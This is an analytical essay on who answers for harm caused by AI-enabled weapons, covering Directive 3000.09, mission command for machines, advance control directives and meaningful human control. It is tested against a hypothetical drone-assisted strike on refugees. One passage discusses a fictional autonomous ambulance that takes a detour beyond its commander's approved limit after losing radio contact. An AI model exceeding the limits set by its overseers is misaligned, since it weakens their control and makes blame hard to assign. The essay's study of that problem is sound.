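Filler gives a narrower account of when these sanctions apply. He agrees that a captain answers for a collision that happened while she slept, but says leaders are not punished for every failure. They lose their posts when they have failed to build an organisation that acts responsibly without constant supervision. On this account, the captain is at fault for not having built such an organisation before the collision.

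### Directive 3000.09

The maxim gives a commander little guidance when a new weapon arrives. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, provides some. CNAS (2023) points out that the revision kept the central requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2018 government white paper explained that "appropriate" had no fixed meaning because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human judgment covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not have to mean manual control. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon into a defined area for one hour, after finding out what is there, may have exercised all the judgment the directive requires. The 2021 CNAS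 paper stresses that the directive sets up a process for senior leaders to approve or reject new uses of autonomy, rather than putting a person in or on the loop.

If a weapon needs this senior review, the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. Before forces receive the weapon, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

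Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop the attack or ask the operator for further input. Software that changes after testing, for example by learning, must be tested again. The department must also provide training and doctrine that teach commanders and operators what the system does well and badly, and the controls must make sense to a trained operator.

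The person who authorises an attack then has to judge that the weapon will be used with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which is the duty of care that Garamone reported. By that stage the commander should have test results, training and a set of limits to rely on, so a superior can ask specific questions about how he or she used them.

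The rules fit Kraska's view well, but outsiders cannot easily tell how well they work. In 2019, a department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to Breaking Defense. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or the department had granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still sharing little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

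Some evidence suggests that American leaders turn down weapons they consider too risky. After the 1991 Gulf War, the military developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. According to CNAS, LOCAAS passed its tests, but Defense Department leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, particularly over larger areas or longer missions. Their decision protected commanders from answering for a weapon whose targets they could not limit.

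### The directive in 2026

The directive and its definitions do not appear to have changed so far in 2026, although a change is due. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, set a deadline of 3 September. News coverage up to early October mentions no new version. One may still exist, since the law requires the department to notify Congress's defence committees of a change within 30 days but does not require a public announcement.

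The memorandum gives little detail about what the new text should contain. It calls for AI that is reliable and controllable and for systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but also for the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. One passage states that commanders "shall remain responsible and accountable", but it does not directly support Kraska's view, because the obligations it refers to concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties, and it does not mention attacks.

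A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary with concerns that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). He also asked how the department would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems, which suggests that he wanted the safeguards to extend beyond weapons that fire by themselves.

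The definitions are also disputed. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. The CSIS proposal would matter more for commanders, because it could bring the software behind a targeting decision under the directive even if a person still fires the missile.

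Congress may also put parts of the directive into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the existing review process into statute and require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the department would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The House version is less specific, and Liang considers final passage uncertain. She also notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds from the testing office that the Senate's scheme relies on.

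### Records as evidence against the commander

Filler distinguishes traceability from accountability. A system is traceable if investigators can use its logs to reconstruct how it reached an output. Accountability means that a person must answer for the consequences. In Filler's view, the proposed records matter because they give superiors the evidence they need to hold the commander to account. A complete log does not make anyone accountable, nor does it excuse the commander.

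Filler's argument contradicts the common expectation that AI makes blame harder to assign. Human decisions under fire are also opaque, because people act on fear, half-remembered briefings and what they thought they saw. A machine may record which information it used and which options it rejected, and the record might show that a warning was on the screen for 40 seconds before an officer approved the strike. Filler is probably too optimistic about neural networks, because their logs would not explain why they assigned a particular label, but the logs would still help establish what the officer knew.

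Filler also argues that commanders have a duty not to use a system they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they plan to use it. International humanitarian law requires them to foresee their weapons' effects reasonably well, so he thinks a simple, predictable system can be preferable to an advanced but inscrutable one. His example is software that learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile, when the same behaviour may be ordinary in the countryside. If the software flags it there, Filler says, the machine has worked as designed, and the person who relied on its certification without considering the context is responsible for the failure.

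Filler writes that commanders who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable have "not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it". By this demanding standard, a commander who says "I didn't know how it worked" has admitted a fault. Filler also recognizes that avoiding AI can be dangerous, since a commander who rejects a more precise system and uses a cruder method may cause civilian deaths that the system would have prevented.

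### Does accountability show fault?

Kraska's four-step argument is valid only if "accountable" means the same thing throughout. In the first step, it has to mean command accountability, because only that kind covers everything a command does. The conclusion is then that a commander must always answer to superiors for an AI weapon. This is true, at least in armed forces that enforce the duty, and it refutes the claim that autonomous weapons leave nobody answerable.

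But Matthias's responsibility gap was about blame. Because commanders are accountable whatever they did, the one who ignored reports of mislabelled trucks and the one whose reports showed no problems are equally accountable for the convoy attack. Accountability therefore cannot be what makes the first commander's conduct wrong.

People who hold this view can reply that the duty to answer is where an inquiry begins. Because the commander owes an account, superiors can demand the orders, test reports and logs. Supporters of the view can also say that the duty covers specific tasks. Kraska includes overseeing, selecting and using weapons, and Filler includes understanding them. This is a good reply, because investigators who look at these earlier decisions may well find a fault.

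This view does not settle what accountability amounts to when a system kills people by failing in a way that no test had revealed, even though the commander understood it as well as anyone could, used it only in the conditions in which it had been tested, and set sensible limits. How often this would happen depends on how far people can foresee the behaviour of opaque systems. If superiors remove the commander, they are penalising bad luck. If they accept the commander's account and take no action, the commander has answered for the deaths but nobody is to blame for them, which is the situation Matthias described.

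Filler's remark that leaders are not punished for every failure suggests the second option. The first also has support, because officers accept command knowing its terms, and a rule that allows few excuses gives them a strong reason to check the machine before something goes wrong. That may justify removing an officer from command, which nobody has a right to keep, but a criminal conviction requires more. Jenks and Roff (2022) argue in *AI Enabled Weapons* that the current theory of criminal command responsibility will have to change for such weapons.

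The view also relies heavily on commanders' superiors, who receive the commander's account and decide on the sanction. Some of them may have approved the weapon. The maxim also applies to them, since an official who approves a weapon cannot pass responsibility for that approval to the officer who later uses it. But applying it to them requires someone more senior who is willing to ask them to account for the approval.

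### The verdict on the convoy

Under this view, the commander of the convoy mission is accountable for the attack because they authorised a flight that relied on the drones. The commander has to explain that decision even if no one can work out why the drones misread the vehicles.

The scope provisions of Directive 3000.09 that CNAS quotes exclude "unarmed platforms", so drones that carry only sensors would not, on their own, have needed the directive's testing or senior review. A lawyer could argue that the drones and the armed aircraft together formed a semi-autonomous weapon. Even if the exclusion applied, it would not excuse the commander under Kraska's argument, because the duty to answer comes from holding command, not from the directive.

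Whether the commander was at fault depends on the orders. Filler considers trusting an algorithm without question ethically the same as ordering fire on an unverified report. The pilot trusted the drones' label, but if the commander's orders allowed an attack based on that alone, the commander had approved the practice in advance and shares the fault. If the orders required the pilot to look at the vehicles and the pilot neglected to, the commander still answers for the pilot's training and discipline, but the pilot is more at fault.

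Now suppose that the orders required a visual check, the pilot made one and saw only covered trucks, and the drones had an excellent record on roads like this one. The commander would have to give the same account to the same superiors and might still lose the command, but Kraska's argument would not show that the commander had done anything wrong.

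## The view that a machine can be commanded like a subordinate

Kraska holds commanders responsible for a machine but leaves open how they should give it orders. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that armies already have a suitable method, because officers have long directed subordinates they cannot watch. The officer sets the purpose and limits of a mission, the subordinate decides how to carry it out, and the officer still answers for the result. If a machine could take such orders, investigators could judge its commander by the quality of the orders.

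### Mission command

Armies call this approach mission command. Hepworth and colleagues trace it about 150 years to the Prussian Army, which called it *Auftragstaktik*. NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command, although practice varies considerably among the countries that profess it.

Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to keep a bridge usable until dawn so that a relief column can cross. The lieutenant must not fire towards the village beside the bridge, and must report if enemy tanks appear. The captain has not said where to dig the trenches, so if the river floods the obvious position, the lieutenant can move without asking, because he knows what the position was for. The captain's short statement of the purpose, method and desired end state is called the commander's intent, and Australian doctrine holds that mission command is impossible without it.

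The same doctrine lists responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander has, and deciding and leading as things a commander does. The maxim that officers cannot delegate responsibility therefore still holds when a lieutenant makes some of the decisions.

### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this arrangement to machines under the name "meaningful human command". It would replace meaningful human control, the requirement that people understand and influence a system enough to be responsible for what it does. They take control to mean that an operator oversees the system directly and can step in. Under their proposal, the commander would set the intent, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine would act within them. It could also split its mission into parts and pass some to other machines.

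Hepworth and colleagues object to close control partly because supervision depends on a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. A drone that has to wait for approval is useless without the link, but one that has been given its purpose and limits can carry on. Another reason is that armed forces buy autonomous systems partly to sense, decide and act faster than an opponent, and they lose much of that advantage if a person has to approve every step. Hepworth and colleagues also think that close control fits badly with military institutions, which already assign responsibility through command.

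These are good reasons to think that supervision has drawbacks in war, but they do not show that a machine can safely operate without it. Jamming that stops an operator from approving a correct decision also stops the operator from cancelling a wrong one. Hepworth and colleagues stress that military robots face a thinking adversary. Such an adversary will try to deceive the machine's sensors as well as cut its link to the operator. A machine that acts alone may be easier to deceive because nobody checks its conclusions.

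The US Army has worked on something similar for practical reasons. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the Army's Command of Robotic Systems programme combines AI with mission command tools so that soldiers don't have to spend most of their attention operating robots. This would reduce their workload whether or not it made it easier to hold anyone responsible.

### Which principles a machine can meet

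Mission command was designed for people, so some of its principles may make no sense for a machine. *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (Bunker, 2020) assessed armed robots against the US Army's principles. Hepworth and colleagues revised Bunker's ratings for the six principles they found most often in Western doctrine.

| Principle | What it means in a human team | Bunker: can a machine meet it? | Hepworth and colleagues: can a machine meet it? |
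|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Commander and subordinates have confidence in each other | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Everyone understands the problem they have to solve | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | The commander states the purpose, method and end state | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | Orders give the result and leave the method open | Yes and no | Yes |
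| Disciplined initiative | Subordinates act on their own judgment within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | People weigh the risks of acting and of waiting, then act | Yes | Yes |

Four of the six ratings rise from "yes and no" to "yes". Hepworth and colleagues attribute this to recent advances in AI and to lessons from a fictional mission they wrote. A story can show that the idea is coherent, but not that a real machine would behave as the fictional one does. The machines also differ, since Bunker was rating armed robots and the machine in the story is an ambulance. A "yes" for an ambulance is little evidence about software that decides whether vehicles are military.

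The rating for shared understanding is the hardest to accept. Hepworth and colleagues say a machine can hold a working model of the mission, its constraints and the commander's intent. But they also say researchers have measured only how well people understand machines, and have not yet defined what it would mean for the machine to understand. The "yes" for risk acceptance also needs qualifying. Software can calculate the odds of several routes, but it has nothing of its own at stake, and in the story the commander accepts the risk.

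### The casualty evacuation

The story begins when an attack leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of immediate surgery. Aircraft cannot collect him because of enemy air defences, and sending soldiers with him would take them out of the battle. The commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle that runs on AI software, which the army has tested and certified for such missions. The commander explains in ordinary speech what the vehicle must achieve, and the vehicle offers three routes:

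- The first crosses open ground. It is the fastest, but the enemy is most likely to see the vehicle and may then fire on the rest of the unit.
- The second runs off-road under trees, with a moderate risk of detection and a chance that debris will block the way.
- The third follows steep, narrow ground that hides the vehicle well but slows it down and may exhaust its energy supply.

The commander chooses the second route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. The commander also orders it to "notify me with a recommendation" if leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time. The vehicle repeats the mission and its main limits back to the commander, as a human subordinate would, and sets off.

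Dry ground throws up more dust than expected, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2–3% to the journey, which is within its limits, and the commander agrees when told. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The best way round would add 7%, so the vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway and sends a second message to say so. It is already partway round when that message arrives. The commander approves the detour, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

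### Who answered for the detour?

The answer depends partly on what the 5% rule meant. Read literally, the order required the vehicle only to tell the commander if it took a longer detour, which it tried to do, so the order already covered the detour. Hepworth and colleagues read their own order more strictly. They describe the detour as originally unapproved and say that the vehicle exceeded its risk threshold. On this reading, nobody with authority had approved the vehicle's action until the commander replied.

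On either reading, the commander was accountable throughout, having chosen the vehicle, the route and the limits. By later giving approval, the commander told the vehicle to continue and recorded agreement with its judgment, but was already accountable before doing so. If the enemy had found the vehicle on the detour and killed the soldier before the commander replied, the commander would still have owed superiors the same account, even without having given that approval.

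Blame is harder to assign. A human driver would have decided to break the limit and could explain why. The vehicle relaxed its limits because of a fail-safe mode for lost contact, which someone must have designed before the mission. The commander's order did not mention lost contact, so an investigator would need to find out whether the commander knew that the vehicle could relax the 5% limit when the radio failed. If so, the commander had accepted that possibility. If not, the limit was weaker than the commander had reason to believe, and the investigator should turn to the people who certified the vehicle and trained its users.

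This gap is awkward because lost contact is one of the main conditions for which Hepworth and colleagues recommend command over control. A commander who gives an order to a machine needs to specify which limits still apply when the machine loses contact.

The detour is also easy to forgive because little was at stake in the story. On a one-hour journey, 5% is three minutes and 7% is a little over four. The commander could still have stopped the detour when the message arrived, whereas an attack would already have killed people. An armed machine that handled lost contact as the ambulance did would apparently break Directive 3000.09's rule on attacks that overrun their intended time or area.

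### Advance control directives

The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from earlier work by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt, who used it for a different arrangement. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) starts from the problem of time. A cyber defence may act before anyone can understand the attack, while an undersea drone may do so little for so long that the person watching it stops paying attention. In both cases, a human supervisor would contribute little. Devitt proposes that people make the important decisions beforehand, when they have time to think, and record them in an "advance control directive".

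Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Such directives emerged in the 1970s, when patients wanted to refuse treatments such as tube feeding near the end of life. In the military version, a commander would work through possible situations with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow fast systems and speed up slow ones until a person could follow each decision.

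The resulting document would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather in which it could operate, and the missions it could undertake. It would record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the legal obligations, and which behaviour was the manufacturer's responsibility and which the commander's. It would also cover safety, the recovery of damaged machines and the records they must keep. The commander who signed it would need to know the machine in detail, while more senior officers would need to understand its main decision points.

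Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility resemble those of Matthias. Both include free choice and knowledge of the facts, but Devitt adds that commanders must be able to foresee the consequences reasonably well. A commander who received only part of the relevant information could not meet these conditions, just as a patient misled by doctors could not give valid consent. Legal responsibility requires an identifiable person who directs the machine's activities and is accountable for its behaviour. The directive would provide evidence on all these conditions, because investigators could see what the commander knew and agreed to.

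Both proposals remove the need for constant supervision, but Hepworth and colleagues want the machine to find its own solution when something unexpected happens, while Devitt wants it to take only authorised actions. For the ambulance, her directive would have to say in advance what to do if a tree blocked the track and the radio failed. The vehicle would follow that instruction, and the officer who signed the directive would answer for it. Hepworth and colleagues place more weight on the controls and norms of the whole military unit, so it is less obvious whom an investigator should question.

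The drawback of Devitt's approach is rigidity. She expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people, who can interpret an order to get the job done. Such detailed orders are close to the kind of planning that mission command was supposed to replace. Devitt herself mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

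Devitt also acknowledges the medical model's poor record. A large body of evidence suggests that care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions for which they can plan. This is convincing for a robot that searches a collapsed mine, one of her less controversial examples, but less so for drones that classify vehicles on a crowded road. She argues that a weapon ought to have a directive if its use is justified, but does not claim that any particular weapon is acceptable.

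The two kinds of directive also differ in that patients decide about their own bodies, while commanders decide what may happen to other people. In reply to a version of this objection, Devitt argues that commanders also run risks, including legal responsibility and moral injury (lasting distress at having taken part in a wrong). These risks give commanders a reason to prepare carefully, but they do not give the people near the target any say.

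### Trust and punishment

A lieutenant who exceeds his orders may feel ashamed and face a court martial. AUSA, which published Bunker's paper, quotes him as saying that machines have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues similarly in the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)* with his colleagues Lushenko and Henschke. He says that people have to make the moral decisions in a war fought with AI, because computers will feel no regret, will not stand trial for war crimes and cannot explain a death to a grieving relative.

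Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot trust its commander, but reply that one-way trust may be enough as long as the machine is reliable within defined limits and people keep oversight of it. This answers the worry about performance, since pilots depend on engines that do not trust them, and good testing may keep a machine within its limits better than fear of punishment keeps a soldier within his.

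Treating a machine as a subordinate does not answer the worry about blame, because a machine, unlike a lieutenant, takes on no duty of its own. A lieutenant who deliberately ignores a sound order bears most of the blame. If a machine departs from a sound order, the blame must fall on the commander, on somebody who built or approved the machine, or on nobody. Calling both subordinates hides this difference, whether or not courts decide that a machine can legally be one.

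The word may also mislead soldiers. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might conclude that it had grown attached to him, when a software quirk had made it give too much weight to familiar data. The researchers also suggest giving robots an equivalent of rank, though only to mark what a robot is suited for and how it fits into the command structure. This still seems risky, because soldiers learn to trust what people with rank tell them, and some may trust a machine in the same way.

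### Putting intent into a usable form

A commander's intent is short because the commander expects subordinates to fill in what it leaves out. "Save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay" does not specify how much delay would justify leaving cover. A medic would judge this from training and experience with wounded people, but somebody has to give a machine those priorities. Bunker also doubted that machines could apply intent well in the confusion of battle.

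Hepworth and colleagues agree that the machine needs a version of the intent that it can process, and they point to early work on the problem, such as Onto4MAT, a formal scheme for representing a team's decisions, roles, constraints and justifications. Another example is JSwarm, a compact language for guiding robot swarms, whose structure comes from the Australian Aboriginal language Jingulu. Hepworth and colleagues also rely on communication before and during the mission, including when the vehicle repeats its orders.

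A machine that repeats an order shows that it received the order and can restate its limits, but not how it will apply the order in a situation nobody mentioned. Realistic exercises would be better evidence, which is why Hepworth and colleagues call for commanders and machines to train together. A commander who had watched the ambulance meet fifty blocked roads in exercises, some without radio contact, would know much more about how its software applies "avoid delay".

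### Centaurs and minotaurs

This view assumes that the person gives the orders. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect machines to direct people in much of future warfare. The analyst Paul Scharre had compared human-machine teams to a centaur, which has a human head and torso on a horse's body, because people would direct the machines. Sparrow and Henschke prefer the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, because people would do the physical work under the machine's direction.

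They predict this because software has become good at sorting data and choosing between options, while robots still struggle to move through mud or handle awkward objects. In Amazon's warehouses, software already tells workers what to fetch and from where. In a land war, people may similarly haul and load the guns while software picks the targets.

A machine can end up in charge without any general deciding to put it there. A soldier's headset might mark someone as a threat, using information from drones and satellites that the soldier cannot see. If the software is usually right, a soldier who ignores it endangers the rest of the squad. Sparrow and Henschke think its advice will eventually have the force of an order. Even the fictional ambulance had some influence of this kind, because the commander chose among three routes it had proposed and relied on its own estimates of their risks.

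Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that machines that direct people might win battles and prevent friendly fire. They consider the objection that a machine cannot respect the soldiers it sends to their deaths, and reply that human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes. They still find it hard to avoid the sense that something is wrong with giving a machine this power. They suspect that the law will eventually assign responsibility to a person further up the chain of command, even if the moral question remains open.

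Supporters of meaningful human command can accept much of this. Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that a squad directed by software may still belong to a company under a human captain, so the larger team is a centaur. The captain can set the software's intent and limits. But the captain makes fewer of the decisions that lead to a particular death, and in that respect is less like the officer whom mission command assumes.

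Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Sparrow surveyed future officers about such teams in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). They asked what shapes cadets' trust in military AI, since earlier research often assumed that junior personnel would trust it. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the cadets were more willing to deploy in teams in which people direct machines than in teams in which machines direct people. In the podcast, Lushenko adds that cadets can be trained to trust minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI in strategic decision-making.

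The cadets' preference only weakly supports the proposal to keep people in command. It concerns what cadets say they would accept, and someone who dislikes the idea of a machine commander may still attack whatever a headset marks. The preference is also a poor safeguard if training can change it. Preferring one kind of team does not mean trusting it. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that American service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. In the podcast, Adam Henschke distinguishes how far soldiers trust a system from whether it deserves their trust.

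### The verdict on the convoy

An investigator who held this view would begin with the commander's orders. Suppose the commander had ordered the drones, through the pilot, to find military vehicles on the road, avoid harm to civilians and report any doubtful case. A human scout could act on that order. The drones labelled the refugees' vehicles as military and flagged no cases as doubtful, so they stayed within their limits.

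The ambulance could follow the 5% rule because it could measure its own delay, but the drones had no similar way to measure their error. Software that misreads its data may still assign high confidence to the result, and then an order to report low confidence has no effect. The commander needed limits that would work even when the label was wrong. For example, the order could have required a second drone to look from another angle, or prohibited attacks on a road refugees were known to use unless the pilot had looked at the vehicles. A commander who knew that the drones made such mistakes and set no such limit was at fault. If the commander had no warning of the mistakes, the orders alone would not show fault.

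Under Devitt's proposal, the investigator would look for a signed directive. If it authorised the drones to classify vehicles only on roads without refugees, the commander who sent them elsewhere broke the directive's terms. If it covered this road and the commander was fully informed of the risk, the commander is responsible for accepting that risk. If somebody had withheld the drones' error rates, the commander's agreement would count for much less, and the investigator should pursue whoever withheld them.

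The commander's orders to the pilot also matter. Sparrow and Henschke list Loyal Wingman, the project on which the convoy drones are modelled, among the systems promoted as centaurs. But if the pilot attacked whatever the drones labelled as military, the drones in effect chose the target and the pilot carried out the attack. Limits on the drones could not have prevented that on their own, so the commander also had to tell the pilot when to disregard the drones.

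## The view that responsibility depends on how the team is built

A third group of writers thinks people can fairly blame a commander for what a machine did only if the team's design let the commander understand the machine and intervene. For example, an order to disregard the drones helps a pilot only if the pilot can tell when they are wrong. If the cockpit shows only a label, the pilot has no reason to doubt one label more than another. These writers can still accept that the commander has a duty to explain to superiors what happened.

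### Knowledge, alternatives and freedom

Walker-Munro and Assaad argue that liability should depend on how the human and the machine interact in the particular team. They start from the three parts of Matthias's test (knowledge of the facts, suitable alternatives and freedom to choose) and ask how a machine teammate affects each.

Bad information from the machine can leave a person without the knowledge they need. One example is a program that fails and gives its human partner complete nonsense. The false label in the convoy case is arguably worse, since nonsense is easier to recognize as wrong. Whether a person had suitable alternatives depends partly on what that person thought suitable and partly on the wider setting. Having no good alternative isn't always an excuse, because someone who picks the lesser of two evils may still violate another person's rights. A team in a combat zone may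 also have far less freedom than a team in an office.

Two more of their hypothetical cases show how the answer can change with the direction of influence between human and machine. In one, a destroyer's automated systems assess an approaching aircraft as harmless, but the captain thinks it is attacking and opens fire on what turns out to be an allied fighter. In the other, enemy hackers make a platoon's armed robot issue false threat warnings, and the soldier teamed with it shoots a comrade. Walker-Munro and Assaad give no verdict on either case. By their own conditions, though, the captain looks much easier to blame than the soldier, because the captain had a correct assessment on the screen and could have held fire. The soldier had false information and probably very little time.

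A commander will often meet the conditions better than the person at the controls. The pilot had perhaps seconds to decide about the convoy, while the commander may have had days to ask how often the drones made mistakes, find another sensor or postpone the flight. But rank doesn't guarantee this. A commander who was ordered to use the drones and never received their test results may have had less knowledge and freedom than outsiders would assume.

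Walker-Munro and Assaad also raise a problem that the three conditions do not solve. They wonder whether a machine has already made the decision if it presents a situation so that only one option seems reasonable and the person takes it. This can happen in a headquarters as well as a cockpit, for example if planning software shows a commander three missions that all use the drones.

### A chain of responsibility

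The proposed mechanism comes from Australian road haulage. When a lorry driver falls asleep and crashes, someone else may share the blame for setting a delivery time that left no room for rest. Under "chain of responsibility" laws, everyone who deals with a shipment has a duty to make their own part of the work safe, so far as is reasonably practicable. After an accident, investigators examine the whole chain to find who breached that duty. A breach can lead to a civil penalty or, in severe cases, prosecution.

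Walker-Munro and Assaad list duties for seven stages in the life of a human-machine team, from design to deployment abroad. Designers should take legal and ethical advice. Testers should try the system in every environment proposed for its use and write a mandatory warning about any safety problem they cannot fix. Once the system is in service, the armed forces should run tests that match their own intended use and let operators use it only once those operators are competent.

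None of the seven stages is assigned to the commander by name, so most of a commander's duties would presumably fall under service and deployment. One deployment duty is to ensure that a human decision-maker can intervene at any time. A commander could not meet that duty with a machine that keeps working after an enemy has jammed its radio, the situation that supporters of meaningful human command have in mind.

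What counts as reasonably practicable depends on which precautions are available, how suitable they are, and whether the burden they impose is in proportion to the risk. A manufacturer may therefore have to do more than an officer under fire. Ordering a second pass over the road was probably reasonably practicable for the convoy commander if it took ten minutes and some fuel, but perhaps not if it meant flying past an air-defence battery again.

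The duties also overlap. Walker-Munro and Assaad quote another writer's remark that responsibility is not a pie, meaning that one person's share doesn't reduce anyone else's. They apply this to a fighter pilot who bombs a target without checking it visually. They say the pilot could still bear some of the punishment even if a programming error produced misleading data.

This mechanism does not quite match the conditions it is supposed to serve. Suppose a commander did not know that the drones mislabelled lorries because he or she never asked for their test results. The commander seems to have an excuse under the knowledge condition, but is liable under the chain if it was reasonably practicable to ask. The chain gives the better answer, because excusing the commander would reward officers for staying ignorant. The two can be reconciled if ignorance excuses only people who took reasonable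 steps to find out, but Walker-Munro and Assaad don't say this explicitly. They see an advantage in the chain because investigators need not settle who "made" the decision or rely on anyone's state of mind.

They acknowledge the scheme's limits. Trade secrets, military secrecy, and software that judges and jurors cannot follow can all block an investigation. Such schemes also usually excuse people for defects that no reasonably practicable test could have found at the time, and this excuse could apply quite often to opaque systems.

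### Tracking and tracing

The chain of responsibility helps investigators after an accident. Other writers want a condition that engineers can build in beforehand, usually called meaningful human control. The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate about weapons in 2013, but for several years nobody had a worked-out theory of what made control meaningful.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of how people control their own behaviour. On that account, people control what they do if their behaviour responds to reasons and comes from a mechanism that is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these two ideas into conditions for a system that includes both people and machines.

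The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The commander of the convoy mission had a reason not to attack refugees. The team would have tracked that reason if it had acted differently because refugees were present. Instead, the drones reported "military" and the pilot attacked, as they would have if the vehicles had carried soldiers.

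Tracing requires at least one person in the history of the system's design and use who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand, or be able to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. We judge drunk drivers in a similar way. A driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of the crash, so we trace the blame back to the decision to drink before driving.

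Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so the account allows more machine autonomy than the phrase "human control" suggests. A supervisor who has a stop button but cannot tell from the screen when to press it contributes little to tracking. A commander a hundred kilometres away may have more control if the machine reliably responds to the limits he or she set.

The tracing and tracking conditions both cause difficulty for anyone who wants a single answerable officer. The person who satisfies the tracing condition may be an engineer rather than the commander, and the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. If a commander wanted to kill refugees, a weapon that carried out that wish would track the commander's reasons, so the word "relevant" has to exclude some reasons. The laws of war can help exclude them, since they give every commander reasons to spare civilians,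 but applying those laws to a vehicle whose status is unclear still takes judgment.

The taxonomies describe many of the facts that the conditions depend on. In the table below, the middle column gives features from the taxonomies, and the last column gives a fact that would count against blaming the convoy's commander. The links between the columns are a matter of interpretation.

| Condition | Features of the team that bear on it | What would count against blaming the commander |
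|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Observability, communication medium, how long the team has worked together | Testers knew that the drones mislabelled lorries but did not pass the results on |
| Suitable alternatives | Directability, task interdependence, number and kind of machines | No other sensor could reach the road, and the mission could not wait |
| Freedom to choose | Leadership structure, level of automation, time allowed for a veto | Headquarters ordered the flight and fixed how the pilot would use the labels |
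| Tracking | Predictability, complexity of mission and surroundings, which functions are automated | No order available to the commander could have made the drones respond to signs of refugees |
| Tracing | Role structure, echelons of command, training within the team | The commander had no training on the drones and no access to anyone who understood them |

An investigator could fill in the middle column from design documents and logs. The facts in the last column mostly concern what people told each other, so the investigator would need letters, briefings and witnesses to establish them.

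### Different weapons, different amounts of control

A rule requiring the same amount of human control over every weapon would be either useless or unworkable. There is no time to discuss whether a ship's gun should fire at an incoming missile, but there usually is time to discuss a strike by a drone over a crowded road. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini (2021) tried to allow for these differences in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*.

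In their model, the amount of control required varies with the weapon and the context, but humans must always fill three roles. A person must act as a fail-safe, helping to prevent a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack. Somebody must be in a position that meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility, a role they call the "accountability attractor". Only moral agents may make decisions that affect the lives, bodies and property of people in war.

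Because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave, they also apply the stricter levels of control by default and accept a looser level only for exceptions that states have listed in an international agreement. States might agree on an exception for weapons like the missile-defence gun. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, which is sensible when a mistake kills people. But the model gives little flexibility until states agree on a list, and they have been slow to agree on anything in this field.

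The accountability attractor shows how far this view differs from Kraska's. He finds an accountable commander in any armed force that has a chain of command, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini think designers have to build a position from which somebody could justly be responsible. One danger is that an army might put an officer in that position mainly to have someone to prosecute. Their fail-safe role partly guards against this, since the officer must also be able to stop things going wrong.

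### Team design patterns

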